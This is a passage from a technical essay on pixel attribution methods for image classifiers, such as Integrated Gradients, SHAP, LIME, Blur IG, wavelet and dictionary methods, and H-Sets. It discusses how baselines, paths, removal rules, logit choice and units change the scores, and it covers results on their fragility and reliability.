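The Shapley value gives the same split, because pixel 1 adds $1-g$ and pixel 2 adds $g$ whichever comes first. Each of these answers is complete and describes a real comparison. Someone could make this edge by lighting the left pixel on a dark screen or by inking the right pixel on white paper. The image and the detector do not determine which comparison the reader has in mind.

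Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. In the example, the first criterion excludes a baseline such as $(0, 1)$, which contains an edge of its own, but allows every uniform grey from black to white. The second criterion does not settle the choice either, because, as they acknowledge, an image of pure noise has no more objects in it than a black one. They mention that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason to prefer the picture but hardly bears on whether the scores are right.

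One argument for a mid-grey baseline is symmetry. Swapping the two pixels and then inverting the brightness exchanges the pixels' roles but leaves the image $(1,0)$ and the detector unchanged. It also turns a black baseline white, and mid-grey is the only shade it leaves unchanged. An attribution that respects this symmetry must split the credit equally. But an ordinary classifier has no such symmetry, because a photographic negative of a cat doesn't look like an ordinary photograph of a cat.

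Averaging over many baselines, another common proposal, still requires choosing which collection of baselines to use. If every level of grey is equally likely, the average split is again $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the baselines come from night photographs with an average brightness of 0.2, the average split is $(0.8, 0.2)$.

### The path

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, but any other smooth path also gives complete scores if it moves each pixel from its baseline value to its image value without reversing direction. For the edge detector, all such paths from a uniform baseline give the same scores, because pixel 1 stays at least as bright as pixel 2 and the detector is linear wherever that holds.

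For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the scores depend on the route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the input $(1, 3)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$. On the straight line, $x_2$ is always three times as large as $x_1$, so the minimum is $x_1$, and Integrated Gradients gives the scores $(1, 0)$. Raising $x_1$ to 1 and then $x_2$ to 3 gives $(0, 1)$, because the minimum stays at zero until $x_2$ begins to rise. Raising $x_2$ first gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value averages the scores from these last two routes, which gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

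There are reasons for both results. Raising $x_2$ beyond 1 doesn't change the output, so $x_1$ is the variable that limits it. But the output stays at zero unless both variables rise. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented one of the two methods, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The same choice would arise for a classifier that reports a cat only when it detects both an ear and a whisker.

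### What replaces a removed pixel

The Shapley formula leaves $v(S)$ open, and $v(S)$ requires a value for every pixel that is not in $S$. Three rules are common:

- a constant, such as black;
- values taken from other images, whatever the remaining pixels show;
- values predicted from the remaining pixels, so that the result looks like a plausible photograph.

Their effect is easiest to see when the model ignores one of the pixels. Suppose that $F = x_1$, and that the two pixels are always equal in the dataset, with half the images white and half black. These are the Shapley values for the white image $(1, 1)$:

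| Replacement for a removed pixel | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value from a random image | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value predicted from the other pixel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the last row, pixel 2 receives half the credit even though the model never uses it. When neither pixel is known, the predicted output is 0.5. If only pixel 2 is known and it is white, pixel 1 must also be white, so the predicted output is 1. Pixel 2 therefore adds 0.5 when it is revealed first and nothing when it is revealed second, which averages to 0.25.

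The second rule scores a pixel by how the model uses it, and the third by how much information it carries about the output. Because neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, the two rules can give very different scores. The second rule produces patchworks unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output on them may be a poor guide to how it handles photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixtures could cause artefacts in Shapley scores. The third rule avoids most patchworks but needs a second model to make the predictions, and that model's mistakes affect the scores. A related dispute concerns suppressors, which are inputs that carry no information about the class themselves but help the model cancel noise.

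Bilodeau and colleagues report that the original definition of SHAP used the third rule, while the most common implementation uses the second because it is more convenient. For images, that implementation departs further from the formula and blanks out groups of pixels. Two people who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities. Another option is blurring, which Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* to search for the parts of an image whose alteration most affects the output. A blur removes fine texture but keeps the average colour, so it represents absence differently than a black square does.

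### Adding the same function to every logit

Even with a fixed baseline, path and removal rule, the analyst must choose which output to explain. Many methods use the logit of one class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that many different values of that logit can give the same probabilities.

Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit for class $i$, and add the same function $g(x)$ to the logits of all classes. The new probability of class $i$ is

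$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it stays the same too. But the gradient of the logit becomes

$$\nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

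and $g$ can be any function. To make the gradient map of an image $x_0$ look like some picture $t$, one can choose $g(x) = \big(t - \nabla f_i(x_0)\big)\cdot x$. The gradient at $x_0$ is then exactly $t$, and the classifier's decisions are unaffected. Scores from Integrated Gradients and from removal shift as well if they explain a logit, because $g$ also changes between the baseline and the image.

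The trick also works on a full-sized network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned, while those computed from its probabilities did not change. Even without tampering, two training runs could in principle produce models with the same outputs and the same probability gradients near an image but very different logit gradients, according to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023).

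Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", which is right if we know only the network's output probabilities. To explain why logit gradients of ordinary networks still often highlight the object, they suggest that a logit also acts as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of its class. They tested this by training a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brought this implicit density closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became clearer and more informative, and pushing the density away from the data had the opposite effect. The extra term lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. If the hypothesis is right, the gradient of a cat logit partly shows what the network treats as typical of cats, which may differ from what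 it uses to tell cats from dogs.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some evidence in favour of logits. Gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant area better when they explained logits rather than probabilities, though methods that weight the activation grids of a late layer did better with probabilities. So ordinary training does not seem to add a very misleading $g$, even though the loss allows one.

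Subtracting one logit from another removes $g$. The difference between the logits for "cat" and "dog" depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, and it does not level off when one probability approaches 1. The same is true of the "cat" logit minus the average of all logits. Someone still has to choose whether to compare cats with dogs or with the average class, but a reader can understand that choice. For tests that remove pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit.

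### Small changes to the image

The third condition requires that the scores not jump when the data change slightly. The edge detector's scores violate it even after all the choices have been made. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the image $(0.51, 0.50)$ the scores $(0.51, -0.50)$ and the image $(0.50, 0.51)$ the scores $(-0.50, 0.51)$. Each pixel differs by only 0.01 between the two images, less than three grey levels out of 255, and the output is 0.01 for both. Yet both scores change sign and move by about 1, the full range of the detector's output.

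Shapley values with a black filler give $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$ for the same two images. They cannot jump as Integrated Gradients scores can, because they are weighted sums of the model's outputs, which vary continuously in an ordinary network. Integrated Gradients uses the model's slopes, which can change abruptly at a kink.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured the instability of maps for a network trained on ImageNet. They made maps of 512 correctly classified photographs with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Then they randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8 levels, keeping the predicted label fixed. For all three methods, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%, so the maps were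 still related. The noise disturbed small patches but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so the instability affects single pixels much more than the rough location of the bright area.

Deliberate changes disrupted the maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched step by step for changes of the same maximum size that would lower the scores of the top pixels, move the centre of the map, or concentrate the scores in a chosen area. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb. It averages over many points on the line, which probably helps because a kink near the image affects only part of the line. In the edge example, though, the entire line lies close to the kink.

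They explain the fragility by the curvature of the network and the number of inputs. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a model with a single nonlinear unit, $S = q(w \cdot x)$, the relative change in the gradient is

$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\, q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}$$

If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,528 equal weights whose squares add up to 1, this sum is about 388, so many invisible changes can combine into a large one. But this model is too simple to explain a change in the map's pattern. Every pixel's score changes by the same proportion, so a map rescaled to a fixed total would stay the same. For the pattern to change, at least two units with different weights must react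 differently. Maps for CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, were more robust than maps for ImageNet, which fits the general argument about size.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map can correctly measure the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs. But that accuracy doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy and gets a different location from an image that looks the same.

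Scores that are forced to be stable can be wrong about which pixel to change. Brightening the left pixel strengthens the edge in $(0.51, 0.50)$, while brightening the right pixel strengthens the edge in $(0.50, 0.51)$, so the correct advice changes abruptly between these nearly identical images. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven that continuous attribution methods can fail to give this kind of advice near a model's decision boundary. Scores can also be unstable between models. In an unreviewed preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of correlated features can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature.

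### What a fixed score reveals about the model

Once all the choices are fixed, each pixel has a definite score. People take a positive score to mean that raising the pixel's value would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the model ignores the pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither conclusion is reliable for a large group of methods.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. In the theorem's setting, a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value and the others stay fixed. The user applies some rule to the scores to choose between two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling.

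The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the small interval of width $2\delta$. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either behaviour inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Networks of $\max(0,z)$ units satisfy this. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule identifies it correctly, and let sensitivity be the same for the second behaviour. Then every rule based on the scores satisfies

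$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches 0.5 for each, and so achieves the maximum without looking at the model.

The proof constructs models that share a score but behave differently. Each model is a sum of one-feature functions, with $f_j$ the function for feature $j$. By linearity, the score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, and by completeness it equals $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. Near $x_j$ the function must follow the prescribed behaviour, but further away it can have any slope. Adjusting that slope can give the baseline average any value, so any score is compatible with any behaviour near $x_j$.

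For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 0.6, the baseline is black, and three functions each output 0.5 at both brightnesses. The first function's output falls to 0.4 at brightness 0.5, then rises through 0.5 at brightness 0.6. The second's rises to 0.6 at brightness 0.5, then falls through 0.5 at brightness 0.6. The third's is 0.5 everywhere. All three give the pixel a score of zero, although near brightness 0.6 the output is rising in the first, falling in the second and constant in the third. The zero is correct as a comparison between brightness 0.6 and black, but the user wanted to know how the output responds to small changes around 0.6.

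Pixels do not interact in these models. The theorem therefore applies to columns in a table as much as to pixels, and it does not support the view that pixel scores fail because pixels act together. Regrouping the pixels would not be enough to avoid the theorem, because the argument holds for any continuous feature and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to several features changing at once.

The result is also about the worst case. A user who knows only the score and the general class of models has no guarantee of doing better than chance, but the result does not show how often the scores mislead for networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time.

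They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine origins, credit approval, chess endings, protein locations in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten networks and drew 20 test examples. For images, they treated single pixels as features and sampled ten pixels. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. This showed whether raising or lowering the feature led to a higher output on average, and whether the output varied by an unusual amount. They then checked how well the scores predicted these two results.

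SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), and a linear model fitted to the network's outputs around the input (LIME). On images, all the methods were near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that their networks for tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to be informative, and that their image networks were not.

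The image results are an imperfect test of pixel scores. The SHAP program approximated its values by blanking out groups of pixels, so the experiment did not test exact Shapley values for single pixels. The effects may also have been tiny. When the researchers made much smaller changes to a feature, the computed output sometimes did not change at all. Predicting the direction of such a small effect is difficult, and perhaps not very useful. But people who read single pixels off a saliency map implicitly rely on such predictions, and the experiment provides no evidence that those predictions are reliable.

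Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, they try $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ and report a reaction if any of them changes the output by more than $\epsilon$. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, this test never reports a reaction where there is none, and it detects a real one with probability at least

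$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92%. Checking every pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately would take about 250,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels changed together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a ten-pixel watermark. The method is therefore practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few pixels, but it cannot search all combinations. Its answers can also be true but unhelpful, as they would be for single pixels in the day-and-night model.

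### The case for axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their axioms partly because they distrusted experiments. If blanking out the top pixels barely lowers the score, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything the network has seen. They could not find an experiment that separated these explanations. If one accepts the axioms, they at least rule out faults in the method itself.

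Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics on sharing the cost of a joint project. It implies that, for a given baseline, only path methods meet four conditions: functionally identical networks get identical scores, a variable that the network ignores gets zero, the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores, and the scores are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues add symmetry, which requires two variables to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always satisfies this. The Shapley value has a comparable uniqueness theorem once the value function $v$ is fixed.

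This is a fair answer to the charge that attribution is arbitrary, because someone who accepts the axioms and the baseline has nothing left to choose. But Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms if a method may average over several paths, so the two different answers for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ both remain. The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use. This hardly matters in cost sharing, where a participant who demands nothing has a demand of zero, but black pixels in a photograph can be part of the object, as with the black camera. Akhtar and Jalwana similarly write that image models still lack an unambiguous definition of an absent feature.

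The axioms do not help with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues either, because it assumes completeness and linearity. Completeness is useful for accounting for a total, such as an insurance premium. There is no obvious reason to want it when predicting the effect of a slight change to a pixel. A plain gradient, which is not complete, predicts that effect better if the change is small enough.

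### Ill-posed or underspecified

The question "How much did this pixel contribute?" is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense, because the model and the image alone do not determine a unique answer. "Underspecified" describes the main difficulty better, because fixing the missing choices can make the scores well-posed. For example, with a black filler, a fixed output such as the difference between two logits, and the Shapley formula, the scores exist, are unique and vary continuously with the image, as Hadamard's three conditions require. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients can still be ill-posed at a kink, where the scores can jump or fail to exist even after every choice has been fixed.

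Mathematicians often deal with ill-posed problems by adding assumptions, a practice called regularisation. For instance, when they reconstruct an earlier temperature distribution from a later one, they may assume that the earlier one was smooth, and physics gives them grounds for that. In attribution, the choice of baseline is the added assumption, but nobody has comparable grounds for saying that an image without its evidence for a cat would be black rather than grey or blurred. Stating the baseline makes the score definite and reproducible, but the score is an explanation only for a reader who wanted a comparison with that baseline.

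## How the answer changes with regions, scales and frequencies

With a uniform baseline of brightness $g$, the edge detector $F = |x_1 - x_2|$ splits its one point into $1-g$ for the first pixel and $g$ for the second. Part of this ambiguity comes from describing the image by two brightness values. We could equally describe it by their mean and their difference,

$$m = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad d = x_1 - x_2$$

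and lose nothing, because $x_1 = m + d/2$ and $x_2 = m - d/2$. The detector is then simply $|d|$. White next to black has $m = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, while a uniform grey has $m = g$ and $d = 0$. The mean has no effect on the output, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give it zero and give the difference the full point, whatever the value of $g$. The jump between nearly identical images disappears too. The images $(0.51, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$ have $d = 0.01$ and $d = -0.01$, and $d$ scores 0.01 in both.

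Integrated Gradients passes through exactly the same pictures in either description, and only the division of the total changes. In general, suppose that an image is a sum of patterns, $x = \sum_j z_j b_j$, where $b_j$ is a pattern of pixel values and $z_j$ is the amount of it in the image. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} = b_j \cdot \nabla_x F$$

so the gradient for a pattern is a weighted sum of the gradients for its pixels.

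The mean and the difference suit the edge detector because its output does not depend on the mean, but they suit other models badly. The model $F = x_1$ depends only on the left pixel, and in pixel coordinates the right pixel scores zero with every baseline. In the new coordinates the same model is $F = m + d/2$. With a black baseline, half the credit for the image $(1, 0)$ goes to the mean and half to the difference, which depends on a pixel that the model never uses. A trained network computes many different functions of its input, so one description is unlikely to suit all of them.

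### Merging pixels into a region

Grouping pixels also changes the scores, even though the model and the image stay the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three particular pixels all keep their values, and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the pixels are added in, the last one gets the full score of 1. Each pixel comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If we treat pixels 1 and 2 as one region, there are two units, and each comes last in half the orders. The region's score is then one half, whereas the separate scores for pixels 1 and 2 added up to two thirds, and pixel 3's score rises from one third to one half.

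Larger regions make this worse. If a model needs all 1,000 pixels of an object and a region covers 999 of them, the region gets half the credit and the remaining pixel gets the other half.

More generally, suppose that $t$ pixels produce an effect only when all of them are present, and that a region contains $k$ of them. Before the merger, those $k$ pixels together receive a share $k/t$ of the effect. Afterwards, the region receives $1/(t-k+1)$. These shares are equal only if $k = 1$ or $k = t$, so merging doesn't change the total when pixels contribute separately or when all the pixels that act together are in the same region.

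Integrated Gradients works better here. For $F = x_1x_2x_3$, with three white pixels and a black baseline, it gives each pixel one third, and it gives a region of two pixels two thirds if they brighten together. But blanking out that region lowers the output from 1 to 0, which gives the region a score of one. One half, two thirds and one are therefore all defensible scores for the same region.

### Switching superpixels on and off

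LIME starts by cutting the image into segments, often superpixels, and gives each segment a switch $z_i$ that is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". It makes many copies of the image with random segments switched off, which in practice means covered with a filler, and runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a linear model to the outputs:

$$g(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The coefficients $w_i$ are the scores. Sevillano-García and colleagues describe a version that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. A copy with $k$ segments off has weight $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, where the user sets $\sigma$. SHAP can use the same kind of regression with different weights.

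Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of a cat's ears is visible, and 0 otherwise. If both ears lie in one segment, that segment scores 1. If each ear has its own segment, covering only one ear doesn't change the output. If $\sigma$ is chosen so that each missing segment cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, a weighted least-squares fit to the four combinations of covered and visible ears gives each ear 0.2. The ears' total score therefore drops from 1 to 0.4 because the segmentation program put them in separate segments.

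There are far fewer segments than pixels, so scoring them takes far fewer runs of the network, and covering a whole segment is more likely to have a measurable effect. But we still have to choose what to fill the covered area with, because an ordinary network processes that area too, unlike classifiers built to process only selected regions. We also have to choose the number and shape of the segments.

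Sevillano-García and colleagues tested how the number of patches affects LIME's explanations. They trained a convolutional network on four collections of small images, divided each image into a grid of square patches, and covered patches with grey. With more patches, LIME's linear model matched the network's outputs more closely, but repeated explanations of the same image were less consistent. The linear model also got worse at predicting the network's output after enough patches were removed to change the predicted class.

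As they point out, the match is closer partly because covering a small patch leaves the copy closer to the original. They suggest that more than 64 patches may overfit, but add that this could depend on the resolution. The figure of 64 is little guide to how many patches would suit photographs, because their images were only 28 or 32 pixels wide before enlargement, so each of the 64 patches covered about four by four original pixels.

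Software tends to let the user choose the unit. According to the documentation of Captum, a library for explaining models built with PyTorch, what counts as an interpretable feature "always depends on the actual application and the user's desire". For an image, the user can supply a mask that assigns each pixel to a segment. Without a mask, Captum treats the whole image as one unit, and a complete attribution then gives that unit the entire difference in the model's output between the image and the baseline, which is white by default. Segments can also overlap. Captum adds their scores when it draws a pixel map, so a pixel can look important merely because it belongs to several segments.

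### Following the image from coarse to fine

Blur Integrated Gradients, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, keeps pixel scores but replaces the straight line from the baseline with a path of decreasing blur. Let $L_\alpha$ be the image after a Gaussian blur of strength $\alpha$. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}\,\frac{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

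The second factor is how fast the pixel's value changes as the blur changes. At each blur strength, this rate responds to edges of a particular size, so the contributions from different parts of the path show which scale the evidence came from.

Xu and colleagues chose blurring because a path should remove structure without adding any. If a path creates a new shape, the network may respond to it, and the map will attribute some of the output to something the image does not contain. In scale-space theory, which studies images at successive levels of smoothing, the precise requirement is that a local maximum of brightness must not get brighter, and a local minimum must not get darker, as smoothing increases. Fading an image to black violates this requirement because it darkens the dark spots. Fading it to noise is worse because the noise adds new spots. The Gaussian blur meets the requirement,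 and it is the only smoothing filter that does so while also treating directions and scales alike and varying continuously with scale.

This guarantee applies only to brightness in the picture, so the network can still detect things that were never there. Xu and colleagues followed the path for 50 photographs from each of 100 classes and noted the last label the network gave before the correct one. For lemons, the most common label on the blur path was "ping-pong ball". Across all classes, the wrong label averaged 8.59 steps from the correct one in WordNet, a tree of related concepts, compared with 9.17 steps with a noise baseline. Their test of whether the gap exceeds a quarter of a step was barely significant. Blurring may therefore give more natural intermediate pictures, but the measured advantage is small.

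The best-known result compares a steel arch bridge with a Maltese dog in a network trained on ImageNet. Most of the attribution for the bridge arose as the blur width $\sigma$ fell from 6 to 3, while most of it for the dog arose between 3 and 0. The dogs fill about as much of their photographs as the bridges do, so object size doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network needs fine detail to tell the Maltese from other breeds. It may well have detected a dog at a coarser scale, since the output here is the probability of one class, which can stay low until those other breeds are ruled out. In a sound classifier, the relevant frequencies also depended on the label. For a violin recording, the evidence for "violin" lay in the higher frequencies and the evidence for "music" in the lower ones.

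The method in effect takes its baseline from the image, because very heavy blurring leaves a flat field of roughly the image's average colour, although Xu and colleagues present the method as having no baseline. For the edge $(1, 0)$ this colour is mid-grey, and the two pixels get half a point each. A reader no longer has to pick a shade, but the method can't account for evidence that survives the blur. If a model outputs the average brightness of a photograph, the sharp image and the fully blurred one give the same output, so the scores sum to zero. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is biased towards shape. In a photograph of a baboon, Integrated Gradients with a greyscale baseline picked out the pink face, while the blur path emphasised the outline of the head and limbs.

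They also compared the blur method with XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores within the segments of an image. One measure was AUC, the chance that a pixel inside an area marked by people scores higher than one outside it. On ImageNet, XRAI reached 0.836 and the blur method 0.738. On eye photographs with signs of diabetic damage, XRAI reached 0.805 and the blur method 0.831. Segments seem to fit whole objects better than tiny lesions. However, AUC here measures agreement with people's markings, and a classifier may have used something outside them.

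### Wavelets and chosen dictionaries

A wavelet is a small pattern with a definite position and scale. The simplest ones, Haar wavelets, extend the mean and the difference to longer rows of pixels. For example, four pixels with the values 8, 6, 3 and 1 form two pairs with means of 7 and 2 and differences of 2 and 2. The two means in turn have a mean of 4.5, which is the overall level, and a difference of 5, which is the coarse contrast. The two differences of 2 are the fine contrasts within each pair. Together, these four numbers determine the original row exactly. In a photograph, the wavelet transform also separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

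In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) compute gradients and Integrated Gradients for wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A gradient still needs only one backward pass, because the wavelet gradients are weighted sums of the pixel gradients. If the baseline sets every wavelet coefficient to zero, it is a black image, and the method follows the same straight path as ordinary Integrated Gradients from black. Any difference between the two maps then comes only from scoring wavelet coefficients instead of pixels.

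They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by restoring the highest-scoring units to an empty image and, separately, by removing them from the full image. The average probability of the class was 0.447 during restoration and 0.049 during removal, compared with 0.113 in both tests for Integrated Gradients on pixels. The gap is large but hard to interpret. If each method restores its own units, a few coarse wavelets bring back a blurred version of the whole picture, while a few pixels bring back isolated dots. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that standard pixel tests assume a shared set of coordinates.

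Wavelets have a clearer advantage for questions about a whole dataset. A scale keeps roughly the same meaning from one photograph to the next, unlike a pixel location, so averaging over images is reasonable. Kasmi and colleagues averaged the importance of each scale over 1,000 explanations. They found that an ordinary network relied more on fine scales than networks trained on images altered to cause errors, which agrees with earlier work on frequencies.

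The user still has to choose the wavelet, and Kasmi and colleagues note that this choice determines which structures stand out. The position of the grid also matters. With Haar wavelets, the row $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ has a coarse difference of 1 and no fine differences, because its edge falls between the two pairs. Moving the edge one pixel to the right gives $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, which has a coarse difference of 0.5 and a fine difference of 1. The edge is equally sharp in both rows, but evidence for it can appear at different scales.

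*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) describes a method that uses masks instead of gradients. It masks regions of the image's wavelet transform, turns the result back into an image and records how the prediction changes. This measures the effect of actual alterations but requires many model runs per image. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) contrasts this method with three gradient-based ones. One of these, ShearletX, replaces wavelets with patterns better suited to directional edges.

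Schnake and colleagues let the user choose the patterns. Their method, DictXAI, writes the image as

$$x = d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j$$

where the $d_j$ are patterns from a dictionary, such as strokes learned from handwritten digits, and $d_0$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. A penalty on the sum of the $|\alpha_j|$ keeps most of the amounts at zero. An ordinary attribution method then scores each pattern. Including the leftover $d_0$ means that the network receives exactly the original image.

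If the dictionary holds more patterns than there are pixels, an image can have many decompositions, and the penalty determines which one is used. For example, a dictionary might contain both single pixels and the patterns for the mean and the difference. It can then represent the edge $(1, 0)$ as pixel 1 alone or as a mixture of the mean and difference patterns. If all the patterns have unit length, the penalty is lower for pixel 1 alone, so pixel 1 gets nearly all the credit for the edge. The change of coordinates removed this ambiguity, but the larger dictionary brings it back.

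Schnake and colleagues put an artificial mark on every MNIST training image of a 6, so that networks learned to rely on it. They ranked each method's units by how much their heatmaps overlapped the mark's known position, removed the top units from the training images, and trained again. With a learned dictionary, accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of training on clean images for all three kinds of mark. Two wavelet methods and a Fourier method, which uses waves that span the whole image, did no better than the original network when the mark was a stripe or a dotted line. Schnake and colleagues were testing their own method, and their dictionary had learned its patterns from images that contained the marks, whereas the wavelets were fixed in advance. Still, the test shows that units which match the pattern of interest make it easier to remove.

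### Sets of pixels that act together

The merging example suggests letting the model decide which pixels belong together. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, look for pixels whose effects depend on each other. They start with a pixel that has a high Integrated Gradients score and compute the second derivatives

$$\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

which measure how far a change in pixel $j$ alters the effect of pixel $i$. Pixels for which the value exceeds a threshold join the set, and the search continues from the new members until the set is full. The default limit is 2,000 members for ImageNet. A segmentation program, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), guides the search so that the method finds five sets in different parts of the image.

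Networks made of $\max(0, z)$ units have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Mehrotra and colleagues first replace those units with smooth approximations. The interactions they compute are therefore those of a slightly different network. The rule as written also groups pixels only when their mixed derivative is positive. For a smoothed edge detector, that derivative is negative or near zero, so the rule would not group the two pixels of an edge.

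To score a set of pixels, they move only those pixels from the baseline towards the image and average the absolute rate of change of the output along the line. They then add up the results for random subsets. They intend this to estimate the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a group's effect that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. But the rate of change is not zero when the pixels' effects simply add. For $F = x_1 + x_2$ with two white pixels and a black baseline, the dividend of the pair is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, while the rate of change in its direction is $\sqrt{2}$. The score is therefore better read as a measure of how strongly a set influences the output than of how strongly its pixels interact.

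The main test, ROAD, replaces the top-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how far accuracy falls. Higher values are better. H-Sets had the highest value of six methods for all four networks, both on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Mehrotra and colleagues also repeated the test with another segmentation program, Quickshift, and with none:

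| Photographs, network | Integrated Gradients | H-Sets, SAM | H-Sets, Quickshift | H-Sets, no segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
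| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

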